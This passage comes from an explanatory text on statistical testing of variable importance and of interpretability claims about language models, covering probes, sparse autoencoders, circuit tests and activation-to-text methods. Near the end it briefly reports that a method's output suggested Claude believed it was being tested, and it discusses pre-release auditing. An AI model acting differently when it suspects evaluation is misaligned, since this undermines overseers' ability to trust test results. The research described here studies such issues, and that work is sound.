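More patients would not help, because the quantity LOCO estimates really is close to zero. LOCO correctly measures what salt intake adds to the urine test, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that salt doesn't matter for blood pressure. *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) criticizes LOCO for measuring each variable's separate contribution and missing the value of the group. The analyst can remove correlated variables together, but must choose the groups before seeing which ones give a striking result.

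### Importance without a particular model

A scientist may not care which algorithm made the predictions. Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, define importance as the predictive accuracy that the best possible predictor would lose without the variable:

ψ = *V*(best predictor with all variables) − *V*(best predictor without variable *j*)

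*V* can be R², classification accuracy or another measure of how well a predictor performs. The best predictors are unknown, so the analyst trains flexible models to approximate both and subtracts one score from the other.

Plugging machine learning estimates into a formula like this usually biases the answer. Williamson and colleagues proved that it doesn't here, under certain conditions, because the best predictor maximizes accuracy, and accuracy changes very little near its maximum. If the trained model is off by 0.1, the loss in accuracy is on the order of 0.01. With 10,000 cases, ordinary sampling noise is also on the order of 0.01, so the model's error must be somewhat smaller than 0.1 for the confidence interval to be valid. In general, the error must shrink faster than *n* to the power −1/4, where *n* is the number of cases. A poor learning algorithm can break this condition without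 any visible warning.

When a variable has zero importance, the best predictor with it and the best predictor without it are the same function. The leading sampling noise then cancels out of the difference in their performance, and the usual confidence interval fails. Williamson and colleagues had found this case difficult in earlier work, and their 2020 framework includes a valid test for it. *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* (2026) builds on the same definition of importance.

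Retraining a large model for every variable can be very slow. Watson and Wright avoid this with a measure called the conditional predictive impact, which replaces the variable with a *knockoff*. A knockoff is a synthetic stand-in with the same relationships to the other variables but no extra information about the outcome. For example, a proper knockoff of pregnancy status would never list a man as pregnant. Formally, swapping any set of variables with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the inputs unchanged.

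The analyst runs the trained model on held-out cases, first with the real variable and then with its knockoff, and applies a paired t-test to the differences in loss. If the loss is no lower with the real variable, the test gives no evidence that the variable adds anything. Salt intake would still score close to zero here, because any good knockoff of it would also have to correlate with the urine test.

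The choice of loss limits which effects the test can detect. *Deep Nonparametric Conditional Independence Tests for Images* (2024) points out that tests based on prediction usually examine a weaker hypothesis than full conditional independence. With squared error, for example, a drug that made blood pressure more variable without changing its average would appear to have no importance.

### A hardness result, and what assumptions buy

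Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that no test of the conditional null can work in general. Suppose the other variables are continuous, and a test keeps its false positive rate at or below 5% for every distribution in which the null is true. Then, at any sample size, its power is at most 5% against every distribution in which the null is false, so it does no better than rejecting at random 5% of the time.

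The reason is that a continuous variable can carry information too fine for any realistic model to use. If a patient's exact weight encoded their salt intake from the twentieth decimal place onward, salt intake would add nothing once weight was known, so the conditional null would be true. But the data would look just like data in which salt intake matters, and a test that rejects the null in that case would also reject it here. The marginal null has no such problem, because shuffling gives an exact test. The problem also disappears when the other variables take only a few values, because the analyst can test within each group of patients who share those values.

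Any useful test must therefore rule out some distributions in advance. One option is to assume we know how the variable depends on the other inputs, as an exact knockoff requires. This can be reasonable when the analyst designed the experiment, but with ordinary medical records the analyst has to estimate the dependence. Watson and Wright cite a proof that no efficient method can generate knockoffs for arbitrary distributions.

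Shah and Peters instead predict the variable from the other inputs, predict the outcome from the same inputs, and test whether the two sets of prediction errors are correlated. The test is valid if both predictions are good enough that the product of their mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/*n*. An analyst can check how well a regression predicts more easily than they can judge a claim about the whole joint distribution. But the test can't detect a dependence that leaves the errors uncorrelated, as when blood pressure rises equally for unusually high and unusually low values of the variable.

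### Testing many variables

A genetic study may test thousands of variables. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 matter, and each test has a 5% false positive rate and 80% power. The study will find about 40 of the real ones, along with about 48 false ones, so more than half of its discoveries will be wrong.

Lei and colleagues suggest dividing the significance level by the number of tests. In one of their simulations, a first pass over 500 variables selected 17, of which only five were relevant. After this correction, the LOCO intervals for those five were well above zero, while those for the other 12 were close to zero. But when effects are weaker, the correction can miss most of them. In the genetic example, it would reduce the power from 80% to about 8%, so only about four of the 50 real effects would be detected. The blood pressure result would not be significant after correcting for even 17 tests,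 since the average would have to reach 1.1 instead of 0.66.

A less strict goal is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the variables that the study reports. Knockoffs suit this goal well. A useless variable is as likely to score below its knockoff as above it, so the number of variables that score clearly below estimates the number of false positives among those that score clearly above. If 40 variables score clearly above their knockoffs and four score clearly below, about four of the 40 are probably false positives. The method needs many variables to work, and it gives no interval for any single variable.

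Recent work tries to get these guarantees from weaker assumptions or less data. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Model-Agnostic Importance Measures* (2026) adapts part of Williamson and colleagues' theory to do this. *Semi-knockoffs* (Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial, 2026) provides p-values and controls the false discovery rate for any trained model. For continuous variables, the method needs only estimates of conditional averages, not the full distribution of the inputs. It also avoids splitting the data, whereas LOCO needed 800 patients to get 400 test cases. It still tests the conditional null, so it would have little power to detect salt intake in a dataset that already contains the urine test.

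Few people who use explanations do any of this. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (Allen, Gan and Zheng, 2023) found that researchers seldom discuss or apply validation when they use interpretable machine learning to make discoveries. *Targeted Learning for Variable Importance* (2024) still describes work on the uncertainty of variable importance as scarce.

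## Testing claims about the inside of language models

The tests of feature importance use only a model's inputs and predictions. Researchers who study language models can also examine the activations, the numbers that each layer computes for every token (a word or piece of a word). A *probe* is a simple classifier or regression trained to predict a property of the text from these numbers, such as whether a film review is favourable. A probe's success alone does not show that the network has learned the property.

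### Probes and the dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity predicted the emotional scenes. Because the analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, some passed by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the same kind of failure in AI research, where several popular methods return plausible explanations for networks with random weights.

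A correction for multiple tests was enough to deal with the salmon. It isn't enough for probes, because a probe on a random network can beat guessing by a wide margin in a single test. The paper's remedy is the comparison with random networks that Adebayo and colleagues used for saliency maps, with a p-value added. The analyst makes *B* copies of the network with random weights, trains a probe on each copy in the same way, and computes

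*p* = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high) / (*B* + 1)

Rejecting the null hypothesis when *p* is 0.05 or less keeps the type I error rate at or below 5% for any number of copies, *B*. The number of copies affects only the test's power and the smallest possible p-value, which is 0.048 with 20 copies and 0.0099 with 100.

The researchers tried this on BERT, a language model from Google, using 1,000 sentences from film reviews. At every layer, a probe for sentiment did much better than guessing. But probes on 100 random copies of BERT also did well, and their results did not differ significantly from BERT's at any layer. A random network still turns each word into its own pattern of numbers, so a probe can learn that the pattern for "dreadful" goes with bad reviews.

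BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. The gap between the trained network and the random copies grew in the later layers, and a test with more sentences might have detected it. The number of copies also limits the test. An analyst who tests all 12 of BERT's layers, and corrects for this by dividing the 5% level by 12, needs a p-value of about 0.0042 or less. That requires at least 239 copies, so no result could reach it with 100.

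The same test did support a claim about location. The researchers trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small open language model. Probes on the embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up for each token before its first layer, already reached an R² of about 0.45. The random copies kept these embeddings but randomized everything after them, and R² fell to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained model's R² was somewhat higher, by about 25 standard deviations in the final layers. Someone who compared the probes only with guessing would have attributed all of the R² to the layers, although most of it comes from the embeddings.

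A successful probe shows only that the activations contain the information. The model may not use it. To find out, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

A probe can find only what a researcher thought to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is meant to produce a list of concepts without any labels. It is a second network that rewrites each activation vector *x* as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

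*x* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + …

Each direction *d* belongs to one *latent*, and for any token almost all of the strengths *z* are zero. The encoder computes the strengths and the decoder stores the directions. Researchers hope that each latent stands for one concept. To check, they show a language model passages where a latent is active, ask it for a description, and measure how well a model can use that description to predict where the latent is active.

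In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models, though the gap was larger for the smallest models. As a control, the researchers also fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token. The score then fell almost to chance, so it can detect some failures.

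The scores for random networks are correct. If a latent is active only on the word "because", then "the word because" is an excellent description of it. But a good description is not evidence that the network has learned a concept. Heap and colleagues were able to distinguish trained from random networks by measuring how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, whereas in random models most latents stayed active on only one or a few tokens.

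### Freezing part of the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomized part of the SAE instead. They compared fully trained SAEs with partly frozen ones on three measures that researchers use as evidence of meaningful latents:

- For interpretability, the accuracy of the descriptions, the trained SAEs scored 0.90 and the frozen ones 0.87.
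- For sparse probing, which measures how well a single latent predicts a concept, the scores were 0.72 and 0.69.
- For causal editing, they were 0.72 and 0.73. Here the researcher replaces some latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", so that the model places Paris in Japan but still says that its people speak French.

They concluded that these measures cannot certify that an SAE has found meaningful features.

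The comparison was less close than it looks from these figures, because they come from different baselines. An SAE whose decoder directions stayed frozen at random values scored 0.69 on sparse probing but only 0.55 on causal editing. The 0.73 comes from a "soft-frozen" SAE, whose directions could move during training as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

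That limit leaves a lot of room to learn. We can write a direction at the limit as 0.8*r* + 0.6*u*, where *r* is the random start and *u* is any direction at right angles to it, so training can set 36% of the direction's squared length (0.6² = 0.36). Korznikov and colleagues calculated that a random direction has practically no chance of starting with a cosine similarity of 0.8 or more to a given feature. But a latent can be useful at a lower similarity. If *u* points at the feature, the latent's cosine similarity with it is about 0.6, compared with about 0.02 typically for unrelated directions in their 2,304-dimensional space.

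They also tried stricter limits, which help to show how much this freedom matters. All the SAEs below started from uniformly random directions.

| Decoder | Squared length free to change | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 100% | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Similarity at least 0.80 | 36% | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Similarity at least 0.90 | 19% | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
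| Similarity at least 0.95 | 10% | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| Frozen | 0% | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

The causal editing score changes little when the decoder is trained only slightly, but it drops sharply when the decoder is frozen. Half of the score is for leaving other facts unchanged, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. Measured from that baseline, the drop is larger than it looks, from 0.22 for the trained SAE to 0.06 for the frozen one. Causal editing can therefore detect a decoder that has learned nothing, but it can't distinguish full training from slight training.

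The criticism is stronger for sparse probing, where the frozen decoder did better than any of the soft-frozen ones. For each concept, the researcher picks the best of the SAE's 73,728 latents. With that many random directions, some will line up with the concept by luck, just as some of the Texas sharpshooter's bullet holes cluster by chance.

The fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing, across two language models and several versions of the SAE. Each version had only three training runs, so the tests had little power. The remaining comparisons are therefore weak evidence that the SAEs are equally good.

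Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from known directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them, with some directions much more common than others. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active for every example, recovered 43%. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the others almost none.

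Explained variance is therefore a poor guide to whether an SAE has found the right directions, but SAEs can find them in at least some conditions. Korznikov and colleagues dismiss TopK's success as an artifact of the simple data because frozen versions of TopK also scored well on real activations, but those scores can't show that TopK missed the true features if the standard measures don't detect whether an SAE has found them.

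### Hypothesis tests for circuits

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components claimed to be responsible for one behaviour. For example, a language model may complete "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73. To test a proposed circuit, researchers run the model on this prompt but replace the activations on every connection outside the circuit with those from an altered prompt, in which the war began in 1901. If the circuit is responsible for the behaviour, the model should still prefer years after 1973.

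Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned this kind of experiment into three formal tests. The null hypotheses are:

- *Equivalence*: on a random prompt, the circuit is about as likely to outscore the full model as the other way round.
- *Independence*: after the researcher removes the circuit, the score of what remains is unrelated to the full model's score.
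- *Minimality*: removing any connection from the circuit matters more than removing an irrelevant connection that the researcher added at random.

The three tests were applied to six circuits from earlier work. Two artificial circuits that researchers had built into a network passed all three. The other four came from trained models. One that continues repeated text passed the independence and minimality tests, and one that completes code documentation passed only the minimality test. The circuits for comparing years and for working out who receives an object in a sentence failed all three.

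The null hypothesis in each test is that the circuit is good, so a pass is weak evidence unless the test had high power. A failure can also mislead, because the equivalence test counts how often the circuit scores below the model but doesn't measure by how much. A circuit that scored very slightly lower on every prompt would fail.

Shi and colleagues also designed tests that require evidence in favour of a circuit before it is accepted. In one, the researcher has to reject the null hypothesis that the circuit does not beat a chosen share of random circuits at reproducing the model's behaviour. They concluded that the circuits from trained models fall short of the ideal but are far from random.

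These tests take the circuit as given. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, examined how much the circuit depends on the data. They resampled the prompts 100 times, repeated the search each time, and measured the overlap between pairs of circuits, meaning the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. The overlap averaged 0.56 across three models and three tasks. Two circuits of 100 connections each with that overlap would share about 72.

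Changing the search method could have a much larger effect. On the task of comparing years in a small Llama model, one setting gave a circuit of 28 connections and another gave a circuit of 10, with only three connections in common. Yet the two circuits matched the full model about equally well, disagreeing with it on 19% and 20% of prompts.

Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the overlap under resampling, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. They caution that instability does not prove that several circuits explain the behaviour equally well, since some of the instability may be noise that more data or better approximations would remove.

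### Intervals for an experiment in progress

An ordinary 95% interval assumes that the researcher fixed the number of prompts in advance. Researchers often check the results as they arrive and stop when the results seem clear, which makes a misleading result more likely. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks.

The simplest version divides the 5% error rate among all possible stopping points. The interval after *n* prompts gets an error rate of 0.05 × 6/(π²*n*²), and these rates add up to 0.05 over all *n*. This makes the interval wider. After 2,000 prompts, a score between 0 and 1 has a margin of about 0.070 either way, compared with 0.030 if the researcher had fixed the number of prompts in advance.

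A better way to compute the interval uses an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and bets against a proposed value for the true average. If the value is right, the game is fair, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. The interval contains every value against which the gambler hasn't yet reached $20. When the scores vary little, the gambler wins quickly against wrong values, which narrows the interval, and in Asiaee's experiments with circuits the margin after 2,000 prompts was about 0.005.

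Those experiments used GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, on a task in which the model must work out who receives an object. If a prompt mentions Mary and John and ends with "John gave a drink to", the right next word is "Mary". Asiaee ran the model on an altered prompt, restored the activations of the circuit's attention heads (components that move information between tokens) from the original prompt, and measured how much of the original behaviour returned. A circuit of three heads recovered 96.4% on average, and one of 13 heads recovered 97.2%. The betting method could certify a recovery of at least 90% after 110 prompts for the smaller circuit and 102 for the larger. Because both circuits pass, the test gives little evidence about whether the mechanism consists of three heads or 13.

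The result also depends on the choice of intervention. In another experiment, Asiaee removed half the units from one layer of a digit classifier and compared the smaller network with the original while swapping activations between images. The two networks agreed 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. Both figures can have narrow uncertainty intervals and still differ this much, because they measure agreement under different interventions.

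### Two circuits that fit equally well

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example of a problem that no interval can solve. A network receives an input *X* of 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy *X*, and the output is 1 if either is 1.

Suppose one researcher proposes that A is the circuit, sets B to 0, and finds that the output still equals *X* every time. Another researcher proposes B, sets A to 0, and gets the same perfect result. More trials would only narrow the two intervals, which both centre on an error of zero. Preferring the smaller circuit can't decide between A and B, because they are the same size. It also rules out the circuit that contains both, which is the correct description of the network.

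A different intervention, setting A to 1 while *X* is 0, refutes the circuit that contains only B, because the full network now outputs 1 but that circuit still predicts 0. Setting B to 1 refutes the circuit that contains only A in the same way. Only the circuit with both components predicts every result.

In this example we knew which interventions to try. A large network may have backup pathways that work only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would reveal them. The paper recommends reporting all the circuits that fit, instead of choosing one, until a researcher finds an intervention that distinguishes between them.

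### Turning activations into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method, developed at Anthropic, that explains a language model's activations in ordinary prose. The method trains two copies of the model together. The first turns an activation into a short text, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Both first train on another model's summaries of passages. Reinforcement learning then rewards the first copy when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, while the second copy learns to rebuild more accurately. After training, the rebuilt activations account for 60–80% of the variance in the originals.

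This reward does not require the text to be true. If a passage is about a royal dynasty, a text that names the wrong king may still lead to nearly the right activation. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared the texts with the prompts, they found that the general theme was usually right but specific details could be false. Claims that recurred across several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so the researchers look for repeated themes and don't rely on single statements.

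Claims about what a model privately suspects are harder to check, because no prompt contains the answer. The method sometimes produced text describing Claude, Anthropic's model, as believing it was being tested when Claude had not said so. Such text was more common for test conversations than for real ones, and less common after the researchers made the tests more realistic. We would expect this pattern if the text reflected the model's suspicions, but also if it reflected only how artificial the conversation looked, so the comparison does not severely test the claim about belief.

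Interventions provide a stronger check. In one test, Claude was writing a couplet whose second line would normally end in "rabbit", and the text describing its activation at the end of the first line mentioned that plan. The researchers edited the text to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to Claude's activation. This redirected the rhyme about half the time.

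Researchers have also used the method to find explanations that they could test in other ways. When an early version of Claude answered an English prompt in Russian, the text suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with replies still in the original language.

Anthropic used the method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The researchers backed up the conclusions of each case study with independent methods, such as changing the prompt or inspecting the training data.
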